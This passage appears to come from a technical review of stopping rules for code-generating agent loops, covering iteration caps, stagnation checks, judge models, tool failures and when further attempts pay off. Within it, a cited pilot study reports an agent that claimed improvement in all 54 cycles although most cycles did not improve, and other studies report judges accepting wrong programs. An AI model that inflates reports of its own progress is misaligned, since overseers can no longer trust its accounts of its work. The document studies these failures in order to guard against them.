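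Hasan and colleagues also separate the rules that their software enforces from those that exist only in the prompts. The software enforces the time lock. The rule that an agent reviews every build before acceptance is in the prompts, so it holds only when the model follows it. The same distinction applies to stopping rules in general. A model can exceed a cap that is only in the prompt, so a firm limit has to be in the code.

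### Claude Code's `/goal` command

Claude Code splits the decision between two models. As Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains, the user types `/goal` followed by a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean". After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second, smaller model. That model returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

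- **Not yet met:** Claude starts another turn, with the reason as guidance.
- **Met:** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- **Impossible:** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as failed.

The second model can judge only what is in the conversation, because it doesn't run commands or read files. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate. The second model can read test results if Claude runs the tests, but otherwise it may have only Claude's statement that they pass. Its check is still better than letting the working model decide alone, but in Macedo's ranking it is a level 4 check of what may be a level 1 result. A user who wants plain code to decide can set up a Stop hook, which runs a script after each turn.

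Claude Code sometimes ends the loop without relying on the second model. It clears the goal after an error that the user has to fix, such as a failed login or an exhausted credit balance. It also stops the loop and returns control to the user if Claude goes several turns without using a tool. This stagnation check measures activity rather than progress, so it doesn't stop a model that keeps editing the same file and failing the same test.

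The turn limit is the weakest part of the design because a language model checks it, when a counter could do so without error. Anthropic suggests writing the limit into the condition, with words such as "or stop after 20 turns". Claude then reports its progress against that clause, and the second model judges from the conversation whether the loop has reached the limit.

The wording may also affect the recorded result. Read literally, "all tests pass or stop after 20 turns" is true after 20 turns even if the tests fail. A second model that reads it this way would return "met", and Claude Code would record the goal as achieved. Terminal states are supposed to prevent this confusion between success and exhaustion. Separate settings for the goal and the cap would remove the ambiguity.

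Hermes, an open-source agent, seems closer to that design. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, a judge model checks the agent's last response after every turn, and the loop has a turn budget. The idea came from the `/goal` command in OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI's suggested prompt for that command includes no limit and tells Codex to complete an objective "without stopping until" it reaches a verifiable end state.

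| System | Usual reason for ending | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| ADK's LoopAgent | A sub-agent escalates | `max_iterations`, if the developer sets it |
| AutoGen | Whichever condition the developer chose | Messages, tokens or time, if the developer adds them |
| Confucius | The model requests no further actions | Maximum number of iterations |
| AutoFyn | The goal is met, or the time lock expires | Time and number of rounds |
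| Claude Code's `/goal` | A second model judges the condition met | Several turns without tool use; a turn limit only as part of the condition |
| Hermes's `/goal` | A judge model finds the goal satisfied | Turn budget |

### Loops with no effective limit

Some published loops have no limit on iterations. A sample workflow from Together AI, a company that hosts models, closely resembles Anthropic's evaluator-optimizer code, down to the task of writing a stack. Its `while True` loop ends only when the same strict exit condition is met.

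The generator's total input in this loop also grows faster than the number of attempts, because each new prompt contains every earlier attempt. Counting repeats, the generator processes 45 old programs over ten attempts and 190 over twenty.

One stopping rule in Shrivastava's study ended the loop only when a model critic approved the answer or after six rounds, and the loop ran for six rounds on all 60 test questions. These results give no reason to expect that the loop would have ended soon if it had used `while True` instead of a six-round limit. However, the critic was a small model and the task was answering questions rather than writing code, so a stronger model might approve more readily.

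To find out how common unbounded loops are, Hou and colleagues wrote a scanner and ran it on 6,549 Python projects that use agents. It flagged 74 loops. They read the code and confirmed that 68 of these loops had no effective limit. The 68 loops were in 47 projects, about 0.7% of those scanned. The true share is probably higher, since the scanner can find only loops that it recognises in the source code. The scan doesn't show that any of these loops has failed to stop in use.

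A quarter of the confirmed cases were retries without a limit. In an assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a template, a `while True` loop calls the model again whenever the reply is empty, each time adding the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation. The loop doesn't count retries, so if the model keeps returning empty replies, the conversation keeps getting longer and more expensive.

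In 26 of the 68 cases, the model's output controlled the exit. This probably works most of the time, but Hou and colleagues don't count it as a limit, because nothing guarantees that the model will ever produce the output that ends the loop. This seems the right standard for a cap. The model can still end the loop early, as long as the code enforces a limit.

### Telling a stalled loop from a slow one

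The stagnation check is harder to design than the cap because it has to predict whether further attempts will help. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests treating a loop as stuck when the last three outputs or sets of files are identical, or when the edits are shrinking towards nothing. Identical files are good evidence, at least if the evaluator is deterministic, because the same program will get the same verdict. Shrinking edits are weaker evidence, because developers often finish a program with a one-character fix and a model can too.

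Shrivastava measured a related signal, the change in meaning from one answer to the next. The program converts each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and stops when two revisions in a row barely change those numbers. On the 60 test questions, this rule cut the average number of rounds from six to 3.9 and used 38% fewer tokens, with no detectable loss of quality. A version that also had a model score each answer stopped even earlier, after 2.4 rounds on average, but used 129% more tokens than running all six rounds, because the scoring used more tokens than the skipped rounds would have.

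Similarity in meaning is a poor guide for code because two programs can look almost the same when only one of them works. The number of passing tests is a better guide, and it usually requires no extra computation because the evaluator already runs the tests on every attempt. Shrivastava's cost problem applies only when the evaluator is a language model that has to produce a score.

The number of passing tests can still be a poor measure of progress. One misspelt import can make all eight tests fail, so the jump from 0 to 6 in the trace above may reflect a trivial repair. The number can also fall when the generator replaces a bad method with a better one that still has a bug. Stopping only after two attempts without improvement allows for one such dip. Macedo's worked example, a loop that raises test coverage, also stops after two rounds without progress.

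Any stagnation limit will sometimes end a run that would have succeeded. Hasan and colleagues used AutoFyn to look for security holes in pnpm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages. It confirmed 13 exploits by round 8, then found nothing new for a long stretch before confirming one more at round 129. A stagnation limit of 50 rounds would have ended the run at round 58 and missed the last exploit. Whether that exploit was worth about 120 extra rounds depends on how serious it was and what a round cost. For most programming tasks, a gap this long would be a good reason to stop. Even in the security audits, the only human intervention Hasan and colleagues list is stopping a stalled run.

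When the check fires, the loop doesn't have to end in failure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends saving the state and passing the task to a person or a higher-level orchestrator. In the pseudocode, whatever receives STALLED should therefore treat it as a request for help.

### How many real loops have stopping rules

Macedo's survey of the Loop Library is fairly encouraging. Macedo found that 74% of the 50 loops name their terminal states and 66% set a verifiable goal, one that a deterministic check, a number or a rule can decide. The two shares add up to 140%, so at least 40% of the loops must do both.

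The survey is one person's reading of one catalogue, and it covers only the loops' descriptions because Macedo didn't run them. A loop can name an "exhausted" state and still check its cap before its test result. People who contribute to a public library have probably also taken more care than average. 78% of the loops run only when a person starts them, so someone is more likely to be around if one doesn't stop.

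For the research paper *Loop Engineering: Building Blocks, Adoption, and Impact* (2026), which is separate from Osmani's essay of the same name, Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues searched 36,487 open-source repositories in August 2026. They confirmed that agents had run in autonomous loops in 217 of them, or 0.59%. They may have missed some, because a loop that runs on a developer's own computer leaves no trace in the repository.

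Their search for a fixed list of stop-condition phrases found none, but when Claude Code read through the 256 repositories they inspected more closely, it recorded a goal or stop condition in 55 and a spending or turn limit in 101. Of the 256 repositories, 39 had no confirmed loop. Between 29% and 47% of the confirmed loops therefore had a recorded spending or turn limit, depending on how many of the 101 repositories with limits were among those 39. Others may rely on limits in the tool's own settings.

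These figures are much lower than Macedo's, but the loops are different. In 180 of the 217 repositories, events such as a new pull request (a proposed change to the code) start the loop, and most of these loops review the change. A reviewer that posts its comments once and finishes needs a stopping rule less than a generator that keeps trying until the tests pass. So the study is better evidence about how rare autonomous loops are in open-source projects than about how code-generation loops stop.

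Lulla and colleagues also found that GitHub marked some runs as successful even though the agent had never started. One project's workflow for sorting bug reports had run 6,290 times, but in the runs they checked, the search found no reports, so the agent had nothing to do. Macedo wants a separate terminal state for this kind of clean "no-op". Without one, empty runs look the same as completed tasks.

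A cap on attempts also limits only one run at a time. Lulla and colleagues reviewed practitioners' accounts, including a report of a loop for repairing failed builds that used about eight million tokens in 48 hours. If each failed build starts a new run with a new set of attempts, only a budget across all the runs can limit the total.

Lulla and colleagues have designed, but not yet run, an experiment on whether explicit goals help agents. Agents will try to fix real software problems with and without a stated goal, with and without warnings from code-analysis tools, and with two ways of answering the agent's questions. A run will end when the agent achieves its goal or, if it has none, when it gives its final response. All runs will have the same time and token limits, and the researchers will check the fixes with tests the agents haven't seen.

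## What happens when a tool is missing or broken

A stopping protocol only works if the tools it depends on work. Every code-generation loop needs tools that test the program, such as a sandbox, a compiler and a test runner. If a language model decides when to finish, the loop also needs a tool that ends it, such as the `exit_loop` function in Google's sample. Either kind of tool can be missing from the start or fail partway through a run, or the model may never call it.

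### When the testing tools fail

The simplest case is a tool that is missing from the start. If the machine has no Rust compiler, no Rust program can pass and retrying won't help, so the orchestrator should end the loop as blocked and name the missing tool. But not every evaluator detects a missing compiler. The one in *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) counts any compilation failure, runtime error or timeout as a failed program. That rule is reasonable when the compiler works, but without a compiler it would fail every program the generator wrote.

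A tool can also fail midway, and sometimes the agent's own commands break it. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes an agent that ran `grep`, a text-search command, on every file in its sandbox. The search reached a special system file and triggered a bug that crashed the operating system's kernel. Aït Aoudia and colleagues use a fresh sandbox at every iteration, which limits this kind of damage. Their agents also keep their best program so far in a separate file, which the system evaluates at the end even if the agent ran out of time.

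In the third case, the generator has a working test runner but finishes without using it. This does little harm if the evaluator runs the tests itself, but it matters if the loop relies on the generator's account of its own work. A weak check can miss a skipped test. *More with Less* (2026) reports on 999 translated scientific programs that went through a simple check inside the loop and then a stricter review by a language model. The review found that the simple check had wrongly passed 117 programs, 25 of them because of skipped verification. This is another reason to check how many tests ran before accepting a pass.

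### Telling a broken tool from a wrong program

Suppose the first draft is correct and the test runner crashes. If the evaluator treats the crash as a failed test, the generator receives an error, tries to repair the correct code, and may well damage it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an analysis of 1,750 coding-agent runs in which most of the models modified code that was already correct. If the evaluator instead looks only for failed tests, it finds none, and the loop reports success.

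A test runner that always crashes therefore gives the evaluator a false-reject or false-accept rate of 100%, depending on whether it reads a crash as a fail or a pass. Occasional crashes can also lower the share of accepted programs that are correct. In the earlier example of a hard task, 5% of attempts and a third of accepted programs were correct. If the runner also crashes on one run in twenty and the evaluator reads each crash as a pass, the share of accepted programs that are correct falls to about a quarter.

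Infrastructure faults are common in large evaluations. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) excludes about 27% of the trials it analyses from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, because of faults such as sandbox crashes, failed logins and interruptions at the model provider. A loop on one developer's computer probably has fewer faults. Ordinary software builds have them too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a study of 1,960 Java projects in which developers reran 3.2% of builds on unchanged code, and 68% of those reruns changed the outcome. So at least 2% of all the builds gave an unreliable result. The 68% doesn't apply to builds in general, because developers mostly rerun the ones that look suspicious.

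Benchmark designers must decide which failures to blame on the agent, and their rules suit a code-generation loop too. *SWE-Residual* (2026) counts an exhausted budget as a task failure. If the network or the container fails, the researchers restart the run from the same initial state. If only the verification fails, they repeat it on the agent's saved work, and they never record a verifier error as a task failure. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) counts invalid tool calls against the agent, which seems right as long as the tool was available and the agent had correct instructions for it.

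The following table applies the same distinction to a loop. A "known-good program" is one that the orchestrator already knows should pass.

| What the orchestrator observes | What it should do | Failed attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| The tests ran and at least one failed | Send the errors to the generator | Yes |
| The program doesn't compile, but a known-good program does | Send the errors to the generator | Yes |
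| The generator returns no program, although the model service works | Ask again and explain what was missing | Yes |
| The generator runs out of time but leaves a program | Test the program | Only if it fails |
| The network or the model service drops out | Wait, then retry the same step | No |
| The sandbox dies, or the run ends without a test count | Test the same program in a new sandbox | Not yet |
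| The same fault occurs three times in a row | Test a known-good program; if that also fails, end as blocked | Only if the known-good program passes |
| The compiler is missing or a login fails | End as blocked | No |

The fourth row is there because a timeout doesn't mean the work is bad. In *Benchmarks as Software*, 11.8% of the timed-out trials that received a grade passed.

The seventh row covers programs that break their own sandbox. If the generated code crashes the kernel every time, the crash looks like an infrastructure fault, but retries will never fix it. If a known-good program runs without crashing in the same kind of sandbox, that suggests the generated code is the cause, so the loop should report the crash to the generator. The test isn't conclusive, because an intermittent fault could crash one program three times and not affect the other.

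The orchestrator must not use these retries on ordinary test failures. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) retries only infrastructure faults, because retrying poor answers would turn the benchmark into a search for the best of several tries. Rerunning a flaky test has a similar effect. If a wrong program passes by chance 10% of the time, and the orchestrator reruns every failure up to twice, the program's chance of passing rises to about 27%. The benchmark also records the reason for every retry and reports scores with and without retries. A loop should keep the same record, since a pass on the third run is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

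### Checks before attempt 1

Many of these faults are easy to find before the generator writes anything. The orchestrator can start a sandbox and run a program known to be correct, then one known to be wrong. If the correct program fails, the compiler may be missing, a library may be the wrong version, or the time limit may be too short.

Running the evaluator on the known-bad program shows whether it passes everything. An evaluator can do so when a script pipes the test runner's output into a second command that saves it to a file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that such a pipeline can discard the test runner's exit code. The evaluator then reads the second command's exit code, which is zero even when every test failed.

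A new task has no correct program yet, so the orchestrator has to test its tools on a substitute, such as a function that adds two numbers and a test for it. This doesn't check the task's own tests, so a typo in an expected answer would still go unnoticed. Bug fixes allow a better check. Before any change to the code, the existing tests should pass and the new test for the bug should fail.

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a related check in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*. In their system, coding agents redesign the software that controls simulated robots. A full evaluation takes one to two hours, so each new design first goes through a smoke test, a short trial of whether the software runs at all. The test passes if the run exits cleanly and all five episodes finish, take at least one step and return a valid number, whatever its value. A score of zero in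 a clean run is treated as a real result, showing that the design is poor. They removed a rule from ADAS, one of the methods they adapted, that treated a score near zero as a bug to fix.

Their smoke test runs on each new design rather than on a known-good one, and it can't find every fault. One of the four robot systems had a logging fault. One search method diagnosed it and ended with a bug report instead of a new design. Two others missed it, kept searching and measured gains of three to four percentage points.

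Time and memory limits also need checking. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected the tasks to need, then chose limits that didn't affect the final scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, although the developers also repaired some tasks and removed others.

### When nothing can run the code

If no sandbox is available, a language model can still read the program and judge it. This is a level 4 check on Macedo's ladder, and how well it works depends on what the model has to compare the program with.

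In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 predicted with 93% accuracy whether a fix would pass its tests when it could explore the whole project and read both the tests and a reference fix. Simpler methods that used a single model call reached 80–87%. Some errors occurred because the model assumed what a function did without tracing the code. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), model judges agreed with real tests on security fixes about 80% of the time, and sometimes rejected a working fix because it looked different from the reference. A loop that writes a new program has no reference fix, so the same models would probably do worse there. Newer models should do better.

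Once a mistake has been found, the generator still has to correct it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer questions, review their own answers and try again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 usually kept its answers on these problems, but its changes were more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one.

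Huang and colleagues found that some of the gains earlier papers had reported from self-correction came from the stopping rule. The earlier researchers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. With that rule, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. A test suite has the same role in a code-generation loop, as Reflexion's results without tests showed.

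Those experiments used 2023 models and no programming tasks, but later work on code supports the same conclusion. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), o3-mini reviewed its reasoning on 26 programming tasks it had failed. It then solved two of them, one with hints about the kind of flaw and one without. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) tested small code models and found that showing a model its failing code again gave it no new outside information. Recovery was associated with facts obtained by running the code. One reason may be that models are worse at finding errors than at fixing them. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) cites a study in which models often couldn't locate a mistake that they could correct once given its location.

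A better judge may not help if it can't see the evidence it needs. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, gave an agent an open-ended task and measured the results with simulated users, which the agent could not access. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. Their strongest model judge read the full work, the latest changes and its own past verdicts, but 44% of the changes it accepted had made the results worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. The same judge made no false accepts on another task, where the work itself contained everything needed to judge it. This was a small pilot, but the distinction applies to code. A model can often tell by reading whether a program defines the required function, but is much less likely to be able to tell whether it works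 with the library version on the user's machine.

When nothing can run the code, the loop should end as blocked and label any program it returns as unverified, even if a model has read the code and approved it. One review may still be worthwhile because it can catch an obvious mistake, but there is little reason to allow five. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends another attempt only when an outside observation has added new evidence, and a second model's opinion of the same text doesn't count.

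### Guards against repeated tool failures

*MANTA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent system in which the software ends an agent's tool use for the current stage after the same tool fails three times in a row, or twice for a search tool. The software then drops only that agent's contribution, and the other agents continue.

In MANTA's results, the software flagged repeated tool failures in 61 of 450 runs, and these runs succeeded 5.4 percentage points more often than the rest. The 100 runs in which some branch of the team produced nothing useful succeeded 38.6 points less often than the others. These are only associations, and the mix of tasks may explain part of them, but they suggest that a failed tool matters less when another agent can supply the missing work.

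A code-generation loop often lacks that backup. It can carry on after losing one of three generators, but it has to stop if its evaluator is a single test runner and that fails, because continuing would leave every program untested.

Another of MANTA's guards would be dangerous in a code-generation loop unless modified. If an agent repeats an identical tool call within a stage, the software returns the earlier result instead of running the tool again. This saves money on searches. But "run the tests" is the same call before and after an edit, so the agent would receive the old test results for its new code. To prevent this, the software would have to compare the contents of the files as well as the calls.

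When an agent runs out of time or tool calls, MANTA prompts it for one last answer without tools and records why it stopped. The user still gets an answer, but in a code-generation loop it would be an untested program and would need the unverified label.

Zhou and colleagues apply a limit to whole iterations. If a design fails its smoke test, a new agent gets the goal and the error records and tries again, up to three times by default. If the retries fail too, the orchestrator discards the iteration, and it ends the search after too many consecutive discards. The orchestrator treats a discarded iteration as if it had never happened, so an iteration cap alone might not stop a search in which every iteration failed.

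Any failure in an iteration adds to the skip counter, so the counter doesn't distinguish a bad design from a broken simulator. A code-generation loop would be better with two counts. Repeated bad programs should end the loop as stalled or exhausted, and repeated infrastructure faults should end it as blocked. The orchestrator should also keep the records of discarded attempts, because someone will need them to find the fault.

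### When the exit tool is missing

If the exit tool is missing, the loop continues after the work is finished. In Google's story-writing sample, the critic can approve the story, but only the refiner has `exit_loop`.

Suppose the critic approves the story in the second of five passes. If the refiner calls the tool, the run ends after five model calls, one for the first draft and two for each pass. If the developer forgot to give the refiner the tool, all five passes run, which takes eleven calls.

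The extra passes can also destroy the finished story, because the sample saves the refiner's text as the new draft. Without the tool, the refiner may respond to its instructions by writing "exit_loop" or "The story is complete", and that text replaces the story. In the next pass, the critic requests more because the draft has fewer than four sentences. Neither model receives the earlier conversation, so the refiner has to write a new story from those few words and the critic's comments.

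The tool can also fail midway, raising an error before it sets the exit flag. Or the refiner may have a working tool and never call it, perhaps because it finds one more sentence to improve. In each case the loop runs until it reaches the cap, and a finished job looks the same as one that ran out of attempts.

The developer can test for this before real use by starting the loop with a story that meets all the criteria and checking that the loop ends in the first pass. A more reliable fix is to have a few lines of code, instead of the refiner, compare the critic's reply with the agreed phrase and set the flag. A code-generation loop that stops on a passing test result doesn't need an exit tool.

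## How many attempts are worth allowing

Published loops differ widely in how many attempts they allow. The code-editing system in *SAFEdit* (2026) stops after three iterations, and Hatzesberger and Nonneman's migration system stops after six attempts. *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) reports that the code generator MapCoder allows up to 25. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) observes that designers rarely give evidence for the number they choose. A cap that is too low ends some runs that would have succeeded, while a cap that is too high spends money on tasks the model can't do and gives an imperfect evaluator more chances to pass a wrong program.

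### What extra attempts add on short programs

Kiecker and colleagues tested four existing repair tools and a simple chat-style baseline with three low-cost models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini). The tasks were writing short functions, translating code and writing tests. Each run allowed a first attempt and up to ten repairs. In every setup, the number of completed tasks rose steeply and then flattened. Most of the gain came from attempts 2 to 5, and improvements were close to zero soon after attempts 6 to 8.

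However, the tools differed a good deal. The table combines the average increases Kiecker and colleagues report for each repair. Those increases are averages over the three models, so the combined figures are approximate.

| Tool and task | Increase at attempt 2 | Further increase, attempts 3–4 | Further increase, attempts 5–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-style baseline, writing tests | 267% | 114% | 26% |
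| CASCADE, writing tests | 14% | 6% | 1% |
| INTERVENOR, writing functions | 7% | 3% | 4% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, writing functions, tests in the first prompt | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, writing functions, no tests in the first prompt | 871% | 14% | 3% |
| LDB, translating code | 32% | 3% | 1% |

With a cap of four attempts, the baseline would complete about a fifth fewer tasks than it does with eleven attempts. The reduction would be less than 1% for OpenCodeInterpreter if the first prompt includes the tests. Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the design of the loop and its feedback affects the value of extra attempts more than the choice of model does. They didn't repeat every run, so the small differences at late attempts may be due to chance.

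The two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter also show why a second attempt can look so valuable. When the first prompt left out the tests, the generator nearly always failed on its first attempt, then improved almost tenfold after receiving the test results. Most of that gain came from information the developer could have supplied at the start.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave seven models up to five attempts at each of 164 HumanEval problems and 257 MBPP problems. Every model improved on both sets. Three attempts achieved 76% to 95% of the gain from five.

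Arimbur also counts how many HumanEval problems each attempt solved. The counts for Llama 3.3 70B are small, so the table includes totals across all seven models.

| Attempt | Llama 3.3 70B: solved, out of those still unsolved | Success rate | All seven models: solved, out of those still unsolved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 of 164 | 83% | 919 of 1,148 | 80% |
| 2 | 11 of 28 | 39% | 78 of 229 | 34% |
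| 3 | 2 of 17 | 12% | 21 of 151 | 14% |
| 4 | 3 of 15 | 20% | 16 of 130 | 12% |
| 5 | 1 of 12 | 8% | 4 of 114 | 4% |
| Never solved | 11 | | 110 | |

Llama tried 72 repairs and fixed 17 problems. Of those repairs, 44 were on the 11 problems it never solved. It needed about two and a half repairs per problem fixed at attempt 2, and more than seven at attempts 3 to 5.

Part of the gain at attempt 2 may come from cleaner replies, because some first drafts failed for reasons unrelated to programming. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning text sometimes interfered with the extraction of its code. The later attempts may also look worse than they would in other loops, because Arimbur used a setting that makes a model's output nearly deterministic and showed the model only its latest program and error. If a repair returned the same faulty program, the next prompt was identical to the last, and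 the model would probably give the same answer.

### Whether models get worse as they retry

Adnan and Kuhn describe the falling success rate as a loss of ability. By their account, most models lose 60–80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts. They tested 18 models on HumanEval and fitted an exponential curve to the results:

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

E₀ is the share of problems that the first draft solves, t is the number of debugging attempts since then, and E(t) is the effectiveness of that debugging attempt. λ is the decay rate, and a higher value means a faster decline. The number of debugging attempts until effectiveness has fallen by θ per cent is

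t_θ = ln(100/(100 − θ))/λ

For devstral:24b, a mid-sized coding model, λ is 0.6438, so each attempt is about 53% as effective as the one before. Effectiveness halves after ln 2/0.6438 = 1.08 debugging attempts and falls by 80% after ln 5/0.6438 = 2.50. Adnan and Kuhn round these up to two and three, which are attempts 3 and 4 if the first draft is counted.

E(t) appears to measure the share of still-unsolved problems that an attempt solves. On that reading, the fitted curve predicts that devstral solves 94.6% of the problems within six attempts, and Adnan and Kuhn measured 94.5%. But this share can fall even if the model's ability doesn't change, because solved problems leave the loop and the hard ones remain.

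Suppose half of a system's tasks are easy, with a 60% chance of success on every attempt, and half are hard, with a 5% chance on every attempt.

| Attempt | Easy tasks among those still unsolved | Success rate among those still unsolved | Solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 21.3% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 15% | 13.3% | 53.9% |
| 4 | 7% | 8.8% | 58.0% |

A curve through the first and fourth success rates has a λ of about 0.43. By Adnan and Kuhn's formula, this model would lose half its effectiveness within two debugging attempts, even though its ability hasn't changed.

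*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a related pattern in real models that made many independent attempts at mathematics problems. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank by a constant factor with each new attempt. The average of that chance over all the problems fell much more slowly, because a few problems had very low success rates. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports a similar pattern within single attempts at software tasks, where longer runs succeeded less often. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the tasks.

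Differences in task difficulty probably don't explain the whole decline in success rate across attempts. Clearing the conversation partway through raised the final scores of most models that Adnan and Kuhn tested, which suggests that earlier failures affected later attempts. For choosing a cap, the cause of the decline matters less than the success rate, because an attempt with a 4% chance of success is worth the same whether the model is stuck or the task is hard.

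The decay rate is also a poor guide to the cap because it measures decline relative to the model's own starting point. Llama 2 7B has the lowest λ in the study, and by the formula its effectiveness halves only after six debugging attempts. Yet it solved only 4% of the problems at first and 11% after six attempts. The exponential curve also fits poorly for this model, CodeLlama 7B and a version of GPT-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem in about two attempts, which left too few points to fit a curve.

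### Harder and longer tasks

HumanEval and MBPP problems require short functions, and most of the models in these studies are old or cheap. A stronger model will solve more of these problems on its first attempt, so results on tasks that it often fails are more useful.

In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) took the 32 problems that four models had failed most often on LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and allowed the models ten attempts at each in Python and in Java. Two were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and they kept solving more problems with further attempts. The other two often stopped improving after one or two attempts. All four models date from 2024 or 2025. Most current coding models are reasoning models, so a cap based on older models may be too low for them.

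DeepSeek-R1, one of the reasoning models, had solved none of these problems in the original test. In a calibration run, it solved 22 of the 32 within ten attempts, and at least 16 of those within four. Part of this improvement is a selection effect. Zhang and Kothari chose the problems because models had failed to solve them, so the model would probably have solved a few on a second try even without feedback.

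More attempts didn't help on some problems. On one, DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs that each passed more than 99% of the tests and then exceeded the time limit. The model never found the faster algorithm it needed. A stagnation limit of two attempts would have ended this run after attempt 3 and avoided the other seven.

*FC-SWE* (2026) has more detailed figures for larger tasks. A base model made up to eleven attempts at each of 500 software engineering tasks, stopping when the benchmark's tests passed. The results are averages over three runs. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's totals.

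| Attempt | Solved so far | Success rate among those still unsolved | Tokens per additional solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9% | 27.9% | 8 million |
| 2 | 36.3% | 11.7% | 20 million |
| 3 | 42.9% | 10.4% | 23 million |
| 4 | 48.1% | 9.1% | 27 million |
| 5 | 50.7% | 5.0% | 48 million |
| 6 | 53.0% | 4.7% | 51 million |
| 7 | 55.5% | 5.3% | 45 million |
| 8 | 58.0% | 5.6% | 43 million |
| 9 | 59.2% | 2.9% | 83 million |
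| 10 | 60.5% | 3.2% | 75 million |
| 11 | 61.1% | 1.5% | 157 million |

The gains are much more spread out across attempts here than on HumanEval. The first three attempts account for 66% of the gain from five attempts, but only 45% of the gain from eleven. Arimbur's figure of 76–95% also depends on the maximum number of attempts, and would probably have been lower with a higher limit.

Early and late attempts each use about 2.4 million tokens, but later ones succeed less often, so each additional solved task takes more tokens. A better model can also help more than a second attempt. After a common form of reinforcement learning, the model solved 38.9% of the tasks on its first attempt, which is more than the base model solved in two attempts, and it used about half the tokens.

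*LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested still longer work. Its 112 tasks include university programming projects and long sequences of changes to open-source software, with time limits of 2 to 24 hours. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, completed 19 tasks (17%) in one continuous session and 28 (25%) when an outer loop started new sessions for the unfinished work. The outer loop allows three rounds by default.

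Each new round is closer to resuming an unfinished job than to repairing a rejected program, because the agent keeps its files between rounds and can run the tests itself, but never sees the evaluator's verdict. For work this long, the first session often ends before the job is done, so another round can be worthwhile even if the first made no mistakes.

Repeating the whole procedure helped much less. Over three separate tries, the same combination completed 26.8% of the tasks at least once, only two more tasks than in one try. If every task had a 25% chance of success on each try, three tries would have completed 58%. The tries must have completed nearly the same tasks each time, with an even sharper divide than in the example of easy and hard tasks. One try uses about seven million tokens per task. Even if the second and third tries covered only the unsolved tasks, they would use more than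 500 million tokens for each additional task completed.

Long runs can also undo earlier work. With Claude Code, tests that had passed earlier later failed at a rate of about 7% per check. An orchestrator that allows many rounds should therefore save the best version so far, as the system in *The AI Telco Engineer* does, and return that version instead of the latest one.

### Comparing the next attempt with its cost

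No single cap suits all of these loops, but one comparison does. Let h be the chance that the next attempt succeeds, given that every attempt so far has failed. Let V be the value of a success and c the cost of the attempt. Another attempt is worth making if

hV > c

If tokens cost $1 per million, the last column of the *FC-SWE* table is c/h in dollars, the lowest value of a solved task at which each attempt pays for itself. With the same model and tasks, the loop should allow one attempt if a solved task is worth $15, four if it is worth $40, and ten if it is worth $100.

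V must also account for the risk that the evaluator passes a wrong program. In the earlier hard-task example, each attempt had a 4.8% chance of returning a correct program and a 9.5% chance of returning a wrong one. If a wrong program does half as much harm as a correct one does good, another attempt has no expected benefit, even if it is free.

The rule accounts for only the next attempt, and *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) points out that such rules ignore the value of what that attempt may reveal. Suppose a success is worth $10 and each attempt costs $1. Attempt 2 has only a 5% chance of success, but its error message will probably expose a missing requirement and raise the chance at attempt 3 to 30%. Attempt 2 alone loses 50 cents on average, but making attempt 3 if attempt 2 fails turns that into an average gain of $1.40. Looking one attempt ahead is enough if the success rate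 falls steadily and the cost stays the same, because no later attempt can then have a higher expected gain than the next one.

A repair can also break a program that was already correct. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, include this risk in their stopping rule. Let b be the chance that the current program is already correct, r the chance that a repair fixes a wrong program, and d the chance that it damages a correct one. The expected gain from one more repair is

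(1 − b)r − bd

If r is 30% and d is 10%, repair helps on average until b reaches 75%. After a failed run of reliable tests, b is usually close to zero, so the risk of breaking correct code hardly matters. It can matter when a strict model judge rejects the drafts. Suppose 90% of a strong model's drafts are correct, and the judge rejects half of the correct ones and 90% of the wrong ones. Then b is 83%, which is above the 75% threshold, so repairing the rejected drafts does more harm than good on average.

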